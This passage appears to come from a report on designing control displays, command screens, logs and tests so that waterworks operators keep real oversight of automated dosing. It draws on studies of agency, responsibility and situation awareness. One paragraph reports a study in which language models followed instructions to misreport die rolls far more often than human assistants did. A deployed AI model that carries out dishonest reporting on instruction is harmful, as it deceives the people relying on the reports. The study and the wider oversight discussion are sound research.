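| Display | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Chlorine 0.2 mg/l, normal 2" | A value that the operator can check | Leaves the harm to memory |
| "80,000 people" | The scale of the exposure | Does not show how badly anyone would suffer |
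| A map with the hospital and dialysis clinic | Who is most vulnerable, and when the water arrives | Omits people whom nobody has registered |
| A report the next day | What the operator's action achieved | Comes too late for the decision itself |

The concentration has to stay on the screen whatever else appears, because the operator needs it to judge the fault and to compare with his hand test. A trained operator knows what 0.2 milligrams a litre means, but on a quiet night after many false alarms he may treat it as a number to correct and not think about anyone drinking the water.

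"80,000 people" supplies the missing scale but not the severity, since the figure would be the same if the water merely tasted odd. It also counts everyone who might drink the water, not everyone who would fall ill. If between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20 of them could fall ill, the number of patients lies between 40 and 4,000. A more accurate message would be "Up to 80,000 exposed. Stomach illness possible, dangerous for infants. Number of cases uncertain." Any fault that affects the whole works would produce the same 80,000, so operators will soon stop reading it unless the words about severity change from one fault to another.

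A map can also give the operator another practical way to prevent harm. Suppose water takes 50 minutes to flow from the outlet to the hospital. If he fails to close the outlet in time, the bad water will reach the hospital at 04:50. A map that shows this arrival time and the hospital's telephone number would help him call before then and ask the hospital to stop using tap water. That would be a good reason to have the map even if it had no effect on his feelings.

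The map has to change with the hazard, as the case of dialysis patients shows. A dialysis machine cleans a patient's blood using purified water, and a four-hour session at half a litre a minute uses 120 litres. Chlorine in that water would damage the patient's blood cells, so clinics remove it first. These patients are therefore in particular danger if the works adds more chlorine than the clinic's filters can remove, or if the supply stops. A fixed dialysis symbol beside a low-chlorine alarm could lead the operator to close the outlet to protect these patients, which might interrupt their treatment. The map should highlight the clinic when the supply is about to stop or the chlorine dose is too high, and give most prominence to infants and hospital patients when the dose is too low.

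### Reporting what an action prevented

The tutors' experience suggests that operators also need to hear what happened afterwards. The next day's report might read: "You closed the outlet at 03:50. The laboratory confirmed a dose of 0.2 milligrams a litre. No poorly disinfected water reached the town." It could add an estimate. If the outlet had stayed open until the day shift arrived at 06:00, two hours' flow would have gone out:

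2 × 500 = 1,000 cubic metres, or a day's water for about 6,700 people

The report should not claim that the operator saved 6,700 people from illness, because many of them would not have drunk the water or would not have become ill from it. It should also cover closures that turned out to be unnecessary. If operators hear only about successes, they may learn to close the outlet at the slightest doubt. After a false alarm, the report might explain that the scale had failed and that closing the outlet was still reasonable given the evidence at the time.

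Illness in the town is a poor measure of success. If doctors normally record 200 stomach complaints a week, the number will vary by about 14 either way through chance alone. Ten extra cases caused by the waterworks would be indistinguishable from that variation. A week with few complaints does not prove that the water was safe, so the report should rely on measured doses and volumes and treat medical figures as a supplement.

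Neither Milgram nor Faas and colleagues compared operators who saw the people at risk with operators who did not, so the case for these four displays rests largely on reasoning. The case is strongest for the map's arrival time, which makes a new action possible, and weakest for any image meant only to stir the operator's emotions.

### Designing for moral perception

Some designers of military systems use the term "moral perception" to mean knowing the morally relevant facts of a situation, such as whether civilians are near a target. Because responsibility depends on this knowledge, they want engineers to find out how their equipment changes what operators notice and to remove any unnecessary limits on what they can notice.

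In one design, the operator and the machine each build a separate picture of the situation. Comparing the pictures can reveal a fact the operator has missed. A working agreement also sets out in advance which tasks the machine handles. Eight naval officers tried such a system and liked the division of labour, especially under pressure. Some did not fully share the machine's interpretation but said they understood and respected it. Their opinions do not show that they noticed more of the morally relevant facts.

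The waterworks could use a simpler version of this idea. When the operator is about to close the outlet, the software would compare the list of people affected with the calls he has logged and display "Dialysis clinic not yet warned". This would help most with people who are easy to forget in a hurry, but it can't remind him of anyone who hasn't been entered in the software.

### People whom the sensors miss

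A display that shows some of the people affected can make the others easier to forget. Longo warns that disaster responders can overlook people their system cannot detect, and this warning applies to drones that estimate a casualty's heart rate from the air. In one study he cites, the estimates were off by 14.3 beats a minute overall, and a third of the recordings produced no usable result. Movement, dirt and skin tone affected performance. If rescuers went first to the people whose heartbeats the drone had measured, others would wait for reasons unrelated to their injuries.

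Longo wants designers to show conflicting data and unclear areas instead of smoothing them into a single colour. He also wants them to count missed people and unusable readings separately from average accuracy. He adds that a map can show flood damage accurately but omit the neglected housing that made the flood so harmful.

The town map has similar gaps. It would probably include the hospital and the clinic, but not a patient on home dialysis, an informal nursery or a campsite. An operator could conclude that a district without symbols contains nobody vulnerable. The display should therefore colour the whole area the water will reach and mark where information is incomplete. Operators should use the symbols to decide whom to telephone, not whom to protect, because closing the outlet protects everyone downstream equally.

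Filling the gaps with personal data creates another problem because, as Faas and colleagues note, making oversight more personal also exposes the people overseen. The tutors were already sharing anonymised conversations in private channels before the researchers gave them an official way to do so. At the waterworks, a symbol on a single house would reveal to every operator that someone there has kidney disease. The local health service could instead keep the addresses and make the calls, so the operator's screen would need only one telephone number for all home patients.

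### Hesitation and manipulation

Milgram would have welcomed more hesitation from his participants. Cummings also worries that commanders who can redirect a missile in minutes will think less carefully than those who once planned a strike for months. But a waterworks operator can do harm by hesitating. Every minute the outlet stays open after 04:00 sends about 8.3 cubic metres of bad water to the town, a day's supply for some 55 people. An operator who stares at a map of hospitals while worrying about making a mistake could easily lose ten minutes.

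The risk is greater if the display shows people on only one side of the decision. Showing only the infants who might drink unsafe water pushes the operator to close the outlet, while showing only a burning house with dry hydrants pushes him to leave it open. The display should show both groups in the same form, with the number of people, the likely severity and the time before harm begins. The company can also settle the hardest comparisons in advance, so that the operator does not have to weigh one group of townspeople against another in the middle of the night. For example, it can rule that a confirmed dose below a set limit always means closing the outlet.

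Even accurate information can be manipulative. Devitt argues that AI systems that persuade through reasons can present true but incomplete arguments that lead people to agree without thinking for themselves, which she regards as a form of paternalism. A photograph of a sick child beside every low-chlorine alarm would be a cruder version. It would look the same for trivial and grave faults, so it could not help the operator decide how to respond. After enough false alarms, the operator would probably ignore it too.

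A manager may also find it cheaper to add such a photograph than to buy a second pump. If the waterworks has left a known fault unrepaired, a display that makes the night operator feel personally responsible for 80,000 people puts him in the moral crumple zone that Devitt describes. The next day's report should therefore also go to the people who control the repair budget, with the same figures for what reached the town and what nearly did.

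## Designing commands and records so that decisions have an owner

An operator who knows whom the water could harm may still see the decision as the computer's or someone else's. How much he sees it as his own depends partly on how much of the decision the command screen leaves to him. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks with lay participants, and much of it measures their sense of agency rather than how responsible they feel.

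### How automation changes the sense of agency

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used a task closer to supervisory control than a key press and a tone. Thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular skill in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight and steered it away from other traffic. The software always detected the conflict. Four versions of the autopilot divided the rest of the work differently:

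| Automation | Choosing the new heading | Setting it with a scroll wheel | Pressing the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Low | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| High | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds after engagement, showing whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay each time, and after every nine trials they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell and the delay seemed longer with each step up in automation. By the logic of intentional binding, a longer apparent delay indicates a weaker sense of agency.

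The most useful comparison for a designer is between the three versions that ended with the same button press. Participants' sense of agency fell when they no longer did the choosing, and fell again when they no longer did the setting, so a final "confirm" did not make up for losing those steps. The ratings alone would be weak evidence, since participants who had done less were right to report that they had caused less. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, also warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate them differently even when the conditions feel the same to them. The time estimates are harder to explain that way, although they showed no effect at the shortest delay.

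Automation can also strengthen the feeling of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without their knowledge, a computer reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. At 90%, a cursor that would have been 10 millimetres off was 1 millimetre off. Participants felt more in control with 33% assistance than with none. Their ratings at 80, 85 and 90% did not differ reliably from the unaided level, and fell below it only at 95% and above.

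These participants kept their hands moving throughout and apparently credited themselves with the computer's accuracy. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution to continuous control may be enough to maintain an operator's sense of agency. If so, a designer could install a lever that does almost nothing and the operator would still feel in charge. Most decisions at a waterworks are single commands, so the autopilot task is the closer comparison.

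An aid's reliability can also affect people's sense of agency. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports an experiment in which people pressed a key to dodge a cloud of moving dots, and on some trials the computer chose the direction for them. Agency was measured by how much participants underestimated the gap between the key press and a sound. It was strongest with the least reliable aid, but only when the aid displayed its confidence. Participants then underestimated the gap by about 184 milliseconds, compared with 121 for the most reliable aid. Vantrepotte and colleagues think participants put more effort into the task when they could see that the aid was doubtful. Participants still found the reliable aid more useful and more satisfying, so designers should not make an aid worse to strengthen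 agency.

They also found that when the aid did not display its confidence, participants' sense of agency was stronger on trials where the computer chose than on trials where they chose themselves, the opposite of what the autopilot task would suggest. This complicates the whole line of research, because it suggests that time estimates may reflect effort as much as ownership.

### Announcing the next action, and what follows for behaviour

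In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tried to restore agency by displaying what the system was about to do. In two experiments on supervising aircraft, these messages improved performance and people's acceptance of the system. These results are another reason to keep the line on the waterworks display showing that the dose will drop to 1.2 milligrams a litre at 01:30.

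Acceptance is a poor test of such a message, though. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, found that people trusted an artificial agent more and handed more control to it when it shared its intentions, but this seemed to have little connection with how well the team performed. Operators may therefore delegate to a bad program because it announces its plans.

Some evidence suggests that a weak sense of agency makes operators careless, but it is not conclusive. Pagliari and colleagues cite research in which people monitored events under their own control more closely than other events, and a study in which drivers using cruise control braked more slowly in an emergency. Those drivers may also have been slower because their feet were further from the pedal. Berberian and colleagues left the link between agency and performance for later research. A message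 about the next action gives operators useful information whether or not it changes their sense of agency.

The experiments support letting operators make some of the choices if the company wants them to experience the outcome as their own. They do not show that a stronger sense of agency makes operators check more, or that licensed crews would respond as these participants did. A designer who strengthens operators' sense of agency still has to measure separately whether they catch faults.

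### Six options or one

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 lay participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. In each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI had greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine situations, the correct action was among those available.

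Participants with one option made the fastest and most accurate decisions but felt the least responsible. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or felt responsibility. Designers can therefore remove some bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a real choice remains.

The one-option group's accuracy mostly reflects the AI's accuracy, since those participants could only accept its answer or reject everything. If the AI had been wrong, they would have had nothing better to select. Similarly, a waterworks screen that offers only "Lower dose to 1.5" would lead to accurate decisions while the program was right, but would give the operator no better option on the night the cloudiness sensor stuck.

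The responsibility ratings need careful interpretation because participants gave them after the tenth video, in which every available action led to a crash. People with two or more options felt more responsible, even though they could not have prevented the outcome. The experiment thus shows that having options can produce a mistaken feeling of responsibility. A company could exploit this by leaving a second, useless button on the screen. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

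It is unclear whether people without a choice shift responsibility to the machine. According to the paper's abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but in the results section the difference between the group with one option and the group with six is significant. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

### How the form of an instruction changes cheating

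People who instruct a program in advance can avoid stating what they want it to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants made the reports themselves, and others had a program make them:

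| How the participant controlled the reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The rates were very similar in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants. In the second, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The categories are hard to compare exactly because a dial setting is not a lie in the way that a false report is, but the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

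Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. A person who writes rules has to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program without stating the lie. When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, close to the rate among those who wrote rules.

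Cheating also depends on whether a person or a program receives the instruction. In the die game and a similar game about tax, human assistants carried out about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out roughly 60 to 95%. Those models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have replaced, so the rates may not hold today. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, attached to each user's instruction. General reminders about honesty worked less well.

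Suppose a waterworks manager controls the dosing program with a dial that runs from "water quality" to "chlorine savings". He can turn it two notches without deciding that a dose of 1.2 milligrams a litre is acceptable. If he has to enter a minimum dose instead, the screen can show how that minimum would affect the town, and the log will contain a number that he chose. The experiments involved a few cents and no risk to health, so we can't predict from them how many managers would behave worse with a dial. But replacing the dial costs little, and an explicit minimum is easier for the night operator to check.

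### Nominal choices: Patriot and APACHE

Some systems leave a person with little real choice. Engineers distinguish management by consent, in which a computer waits for approval before it acts, from management by exception, in which it acts unless somebody objects. The Patriot crews who shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 worked under management by exception, so their silence counted as agreement. According to Cummings, they had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

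Reading a 20-word message would have taken about half of that time, leaving a crew member five seconds to doubt the classification, find other evidence and act on it. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado put the time available at about a minute. It found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and that the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. More time does little to help people who have no independent evidence and have learned not to hesitate.

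Doctors who use APACHE, the hospital tool in Cummings's other example, usually have much longer to think. The tool estimates a patient's risk of death from age, long-term illness and measurements such as blood pressure. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 95% chance of dying. If the estimate is accurate, about five will survive, but doctors can't tell from it which ones.

A doctor who stops treatment can point to the tool's estimate, while one who continues may have to justify the use of a scarce bed. If a hospital asks for reasons only when a doctor departs from the estimate, the tool's advice gradually becomes a rule, even though nobody decided to make it one. The hospital could prevent this by asking for the same short explanation whether or not the doctor follows the estimate, including something about the patient that the tool did not measure.

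The Patriot and APACHE cases call for different remedies. A missile crew needs either more time and better evidence or stricter limits on what the system may attack. A hospital has enough time but needs to make disagreeing with the system as easy as agreeing with it.

### Blaming the computer and blaming the operator

People sometimes treat the computer as the owner of a decision. In *"It's the Computer's Fault"* (1995), Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students. Most (83%) attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, and 21% (about six students) consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample was small and none of the students was supervising a plant, but they presumably understood how programs work better than most people do.

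The drone participants, too, held the AI about as responsible as its developer. Faas and colleagues point out that this conflicts with most philosophical accounts, which reserve moral agency for beings with capacities that computers lack. They also warn that overseers who think of an AI as a moral agent may assume that its recommendation already takes ethics into account.

The wording of a screen can discourage that assumption. The message "I recommend 1.5" makes the program sound like a colleague, while "Dosing rule 14 gives 1.5. Rule approved by the chief chemist, 3 March" identifies a person who can defend or change the rule. A neural network may have no single rule to name, but somebody still approved its use and set limits on what it may do.

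Blame can also fall on whoever was nearest to the accident. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators received much of the blame even though the valve light had misled them.

A single decision can suffer from both problems. The operator thinks the program decided, the company points to his click on "approve", and no one examines the rule that produced the recommendation.

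### Measuring the operator's share in a decision

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to outcomes. They ask how uncertain the outcome still is to someone who knows everything the automation contributed:

human responsibility = H(outcome, given the automation's contribution) ÷ H(outcome)

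H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability p, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0.

Suppose that the waterworks program advises closing the outlet in half of all doubtful cases and keeping it open in the other half. The operator goes against both kinds of advice equally often, so he also closes the outlet in half of the cases, and the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. His responsibility depends on how often he departs from the advice:

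| Operator departs from the advice | Entropy once the advice is known | Human responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 0% |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| Half of the time | 1 bit | 100% |

The top row describes an operator who approves everything. His name appears on every decision, but anyone could have predicted each outcome from the program's advice alone. A company can use the measure to notice this in its own records.

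The measure does not assess the quality of the operator's contribution. Someone who ignores the program and tosses a coin falls in the bottom row, with 100%. It is also an average, so it cannot determine who is to blame for a single event. An operator who follows the advice 999 times and then wrongly overrides it plainly contributed to the last outcome. Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, which is only part of what philosophers require for blame.

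The score also depends on which cases the company counts. If it counts only those in which the program proposed an action, the advice is always "yes". Knowing the advice then removes no uncertainty about the operator's decision, and an operator who refuses one request in 100 scores 100%. The count has to include cases in which the program assessed the situation and proposed nothing.

Douer and Meyer (2021) later compared the model with people's behaviour in two laboratory classification tasks. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the responsibility participants took and the responsibility they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on the aid less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was optimal. This is a reason not to set a high responsibility score as a target, because a company could reach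 it by encouraging weak operators to overrule good advice.

### Who is in control now

At the waterworks, a strip at the top of every screen could show who or what controls each important item: "Dose: program, since 22:10. Outlet: J. Osei, since 18:00. Standby pump: nobody." The last entry matters most, because an item that nobody controls is easy to overlook when everyone assumes that someone else is controlling it.

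Uncertainty about control may affect how people experience their own actions. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, cite an experiment in which participants showed a weaker sense of agency for effects they had caused when they believed another agent had caused them. Wen and colleagues describe a more dangerous confusion in cars, where drivers may treat a system that needs constant supervision as though it would alert them whenever they needed to intervene. The strip should therefore also state whether the program will alert the operator when he needs to intervene or whether he has to notice the problem himself.

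### Handing over control

Pilots hand over an aircraft in a short spoken exchange. One offers the controls, the other accepts them aloud, and the first confirms. Software can follow the same pattern:

1. The program states what it wants to hand over, why, the measured state and the deadline.
2. It keeps control until somebody accepts.
3. The operator accepts by entering the current weight of the chlorine drum.
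4. The strip changes to his name, and the program confirms that it has stopped giving commands.
5. If nobody accepts within five minutes, the software calls the duty manager.
6. If there is still no response by 03:50, the outlet starts to close automatically, which takes the ten minutes left before poorly disinfected water would reach it.

The fourth step prevents a program from continuing to adjust the pump after the operator thinks he has taken over. If the program fails and cannot keep control, the equipment should go to a safe state chosen beforehand, and the strip should show "nobody" until a person accepts control.

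A handover also needs a latest acceptable time. Suppose that the operator needs 10 minutes to understand the fault, 15 to test the water by hand and 10 to close the outlet:

latest handover = 04:00 − (10 + 15 + 10) minutes = 03:25

If the program hands over at 03:45, the operator can no longer complete those steps and takes on only the blame. After 03:25, the automatic closure should keep controlling the outlet, and the engineers who set its limits should own that decision. The operator can still close the outlet earlier if he already has enough evidence.

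### Sharing a decision

A company may try to make a decision safer by requiring two people to approve it. If each misses 20% of faults and they check independently, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if each checks less carefully because the other is also checking, and each misses 50% as a result, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which is more than the 20% that one careful person would miss.

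An order can weaken ownership of a decision for both the person who gives it and the person who receives it. Pagliari and colleagues describe research in which people who received coercive instructions had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. Those who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves.

The waterworks can reduce both problems by making each person responsible for a different question. The operator is responsible for the hand test and the duty manager for the effect on the town's supply, and the screen shows each name beside the relevant question. Having a second person sign the same statement helps less, because neither person can tell which part they were supposed to check. The strip must show who makes the final decision before any disagreement arises.

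### Confirming and refusing a command

"Are you sure?" gives the operator nothing to think about. A useful confirmation states what each choice will do:

| Button | Effect stated beside it |
|---|---|
| Close outlet | Supply from the works stops at 03:50. The tower lasts until about 07:50. Dosing must work again by 05:50. |
| Keep outlet open | Poorly disinfected water enters the town supply from 04:00. Up to 80,000 people exposed. |

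The labels repeat the action because an operator in a hurry may read only the button, and "OK" or "Cancel" could mean either choice. The screen also presents keeping the outlet open as a decision with its own consequences. Like the agents' approval prompts, such a screen belongs only on actions in the harm table.

The autopilot task suggests involving the operator before the final click to approve a command. He could set the new dose himself and then see the predicted chlorine level in the tank, instead of approving a dose the system has filled in. This may strengthen his sense of agency, and it gives him a chance to notice an odd dose. When a command is urgent, a filled-in value is better.

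The operator must be able to refuse a proposal as quickly as he can accept it, and his refusal must change what the program does. When the program proposes lowering the dose from 2 to 1.5 milligrams a litre, he needs at least three alternatives: hold the dose at 2, enter another value, or hold it until a hand test is complete. The program should not repeat the same proposal every five minutes until he accepts it. A refusal could last until a time shown on the screen or until the measurements change by a stated amount, and the operator can add his reason later.

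The screen also has to show what will happen if nobody responds. If nobody responds to a proposal to lower the chlorine, the dose should stay where it is. If nobody responds to a confirmed low dose, the outlet should close, because the waterworks can reopen it later but cannot recall water that has reached people's kitchens.

### Logs that protect operators or make scapegoats of them

Suppose that the outlet stayed open and the company investigates. Its log contains one line: "03:52, operator approved: keep outlet open." That looks like a reckless decision. A fuller record of the same moment might contain:

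- the prompt appeared at 03:51:40 and allowed 20 seconds for a response
- the screen showed the commanded dose of 2 milligrams a litre and no measured dose
- "Close outlet" was greyed out because the duty manager had not answered
- the operator had telephoned the manager at 03:20 and 03:35

The longer record shows that he had neither the knowledge nor the authority to decide differently. A fair log must also be able to count against him. If the screen had shown a measured dose of 0.2, a working "Close outlet" button and half an hour to act, he would have much more to explain.

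What people conclude about a crash can depend heavily on which records they examine. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Video from inside the car showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the crash. The car's data showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

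The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for inadequate safety management and for rarely reviewing its videos of drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The video alone would have shown only her failure. The other records did not excuse her, but they showed that the company had relied on her attention while doing little to check or support it.

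To reconstruct a decision, the waterworks needs to store what the operator could see as well as what he did. This includes the readings and their age, the windows that were open, any shelved alarms, the choices on offer and the version of the software. The simplest method is to save images of the screens. If four screens each produce a half-megabyte image every ten seconds, a 12-hour shift needs:

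4 × 4,320 × 0.5 = 8,640 megabytes, or about 8.6 gigabytes

Saving an image of the display every ten seconds takes little storage space, even if the images are kept for a few months. A prompt that lasts five seconds could fall between two images, so the software should also save one whenever a prompt appears or somebody answers it. All the clocks must agree, or the log may show an answer before its prompt.

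A screenshot proves that a reading was on the screen, but not that the operator noticed it. Investigators should ask him what he understood before they show him the record, since seeing it first may unintentionally change what he remembers. Eye tracking would provide more evidence, but constant surveillance could make a dull job unpleasant.

Operators and their representatives should have the same access to the log as managers. If only managers can search it, they can select the lines that show an operator's mistake and leave out the rest. After a serious event, an outside body should receive a copy that the company cannot alter.

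Software usually records an operator's every click but not the decisions managers make in meetings and telephone calls. The waterworks should keep the decisions that affected the night's events in the same file as the operator's clicks: who set the minimum dose, who approved the 20-second limit, and who turned down a second chlorine analyser. If the operator had reported the faulty pump three weeks earlier, the file should also include that report and the answer to it.

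## Testing whether a display achieves these aims

Tests can find many of a display's weaknesses before anyone relies on it, while logs can help find them after an accident. It makes sense to start with the easiest test, comparing the display's content with the harm table, and then to try prototypes with operators, run faults on a simulator, and monitor the display in service.

The company first has to decide what counts as success. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A test that covered only handovers would not reveal that a waterworks operator who takes over smoothly whenever the dosing program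 hands back control also accepts its bad advice for the rest of the night.

### Checking the content and trying prototypes

For the content check, a reviewer looks on the screens for the evidence, action, deadline and person with authority listed in each row of the harm table. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar check, called task support verification, in which the reviewer also looks for items on the screen that no task needs. A reviewer would fail the old waterworks display within minutes because it shows only the commanded dose. But the check cannot show whether a tired operator would notice a reading that is on the screen.

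Designers can begin testing a display with a prototype by showing operators a mock-up of a fault and asking how much chlorine is reaching the water, what they would do and by when. Six operators are enough to find common confusions. If a label misleads one operator in three, the chance that it misleads at least one of the six is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%. If it misleads one in 20, the chance is only 26%.

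The NRC advises against using people in the final test who have already taken part in earlier ones. A waterworks with eight operators would soon run out of new participants, so it may have to borrow operators from neighbouring companies.

### Asking operators what they know

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised, stops the simulator at moments that operators cannot predict, hides the screens and asks questions with checkable answers. At the waterworks, the questions could follow her three levels:

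- perception: how much chlorine is the pump delivering?
- comprehension: is the water now entering the tank getting enough chlorine?
- projection: when will that water reach the outlet?

Scoring each level separately helps designers locate the problem. For example, an operator who gets only the last question right knows how the plant works but has misread its state.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 reviews covering 38 measurement tools and recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. Researchers who used SAGAT found the difference they expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) reports the same 94%, compared with 64% for the main alternative. But Endsley was evaluating her own method, and this scoring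 counts a study against a tool even if the expected difference did not exist. Evidence on reliability is also limited. Researchers usually want internal consistency of at least 0.70, but SAGAT's ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 in one study of nursing students.

SAGAT questions can also alert an operator to a fault. An operator who has just been asked about the pump will look at it when the screens return. Testers should therefore include questions about healthy equipment and measure detection times in separate runs.

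The rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the screens on and asks one question at a time while the operator works. Testers record the accuracy and speed of each answer. This suits displays because a good one lets people find a fact quickly without having to remember it. But operators can postpone a question until they are less busy, so testers may learn little about the busiest moments. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT. Endsley found the two methods equally good at predicting performance.

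The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate their own awareness after a run. It is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the run, but most studies that Moens and colleagues cite found no significant correlation between these ratings and answers to factual questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people tend to rate themselves higher after a run that went well. An operator who trusts a false reading of 1 kilogram an hour would probably rate his awareness as excellent. SART is more useful alongside SAGAT, because operators who rate their awareness highly but answer the questions wrongly have misplaced confidence.

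### Measuring what operators do

Detection time runs from the start of a fault until the operator recognises it, and recovery time runs from the same point until the plant is safe again. Averages can mislead if some operators never notice the fault. For example, all ten operators using one display might detect a fault, taking 40 minutes on average, while with another display five detect it after 20 minutes and five miss it. The second display has the better average only because the average leaves out the five who missed the fault. The share of operators who act before the deadline is a better main measure.

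Tests should also include busy periods. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task with uncrewed vehicles. Asking people to rate their workload may not be enough. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) reports that brain and heart measurements in simulated nuclear emergencies detected some effects of automation that these ratings missed.

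Eye tracking shows where operators look, so it provides evidence only about perception. It can show that an operator never looked at the measured dose, but not whether an operator who did look understood it. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation. Glasses and changing light also interfere with the tracking.

Cross-checks are closer to the behaviour the designers want. Testers can score them much as the researchers did in the spacecraft experiment with students, by counting how much of the relevant evidence the operator consults before acting:

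cross-check rate = relevant items consulted before the command ÷ relevant items available

An operator advised to lower the chlorine dose might have four things to check: the age of the cloudiness reading, the day's rainfall, a jar of river water and a hand test. The score is the share of these the operator checks before accepting the advice. Checking two gives a score of 50%, and checking another afterwards does not raise it.

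Clicks are a poor way to count cross-checks when comparing two displays. If the new display always shows a reading, operators don't have to click to see it, so they will seem to check less. Testers can use eye tracking for such readings and count physical checks, such as hand tests, directly. They should also score the operators' decisions, because operators can look at readings that contradict wrong advice and still follow the advice.

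### Measuring responsibility

There is no good single measure of how far operators treat a decision as their own. Four possible measures capture different things:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating: "How far was this outcome your doing?" | The operator's own judgement | Whether the judgement is justified; people may give the expected answer |
| Intentional binding | Sense of agency over a brief action | Failures to act, and effects that come hours later |
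| "Who could be harmed, how badly and when?" | Knowledge of the consequences | Whether the operator feels responsible for them |
| Overriding advice | Willingness to act on one's own judgement | The reason, which may be a general dislike of the program |

Before revealing the outcome, testers should ask operators to rate how responsible they feel, since a bad result may change the answer. They should not treat the highest rating as the best, because the display may be giving operators a feeling of control that they do not have. To check for this, testers can run the same fault with two groups of operators, one with a working outlet button and one with the button locked. Equal ratings from the two groups would suggest this problem.

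Testers can mark operators' answers to the question about who is affected against the harm table. They should ask this question after the decision, because asking earlier would remind operators of the people involved.

A test should count overrides of right and wrong advice separately. Two operators might each reject nine of ten wrong recommendations, while one rejects one of ten right ones and the other rejects eight. The rejection rates for wrong and right advice then differ by 80 percentage points for the first operator but only 10 for the second, who has more or less stopped using the program.

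For a waterworks, the most useful measures seem to be overrides and the question about who is affected, because testers can tell good responses from bad ones. Ratings can supplement these measures, but intentional binding suits only laboratory tasks.

### Integrated system validation in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has the most developed procedure for a final test. Integrated system validation puts complete crews, procedures, software and equipment through realistic scenarios on a simulator. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), in *Integrated System Validation*, set out a method for the NRC, and the 2012 edition of NUREG-0711, its guide for reviewing human-factors work, lists what it expects from applicants:

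1. People who had no part in the design run the validation.
2. The simulator reproduces the control room closely, including its noise, lighting and delays in the data.
3. The participants are representative plant personnel, such as licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The company must not pick its best crews.
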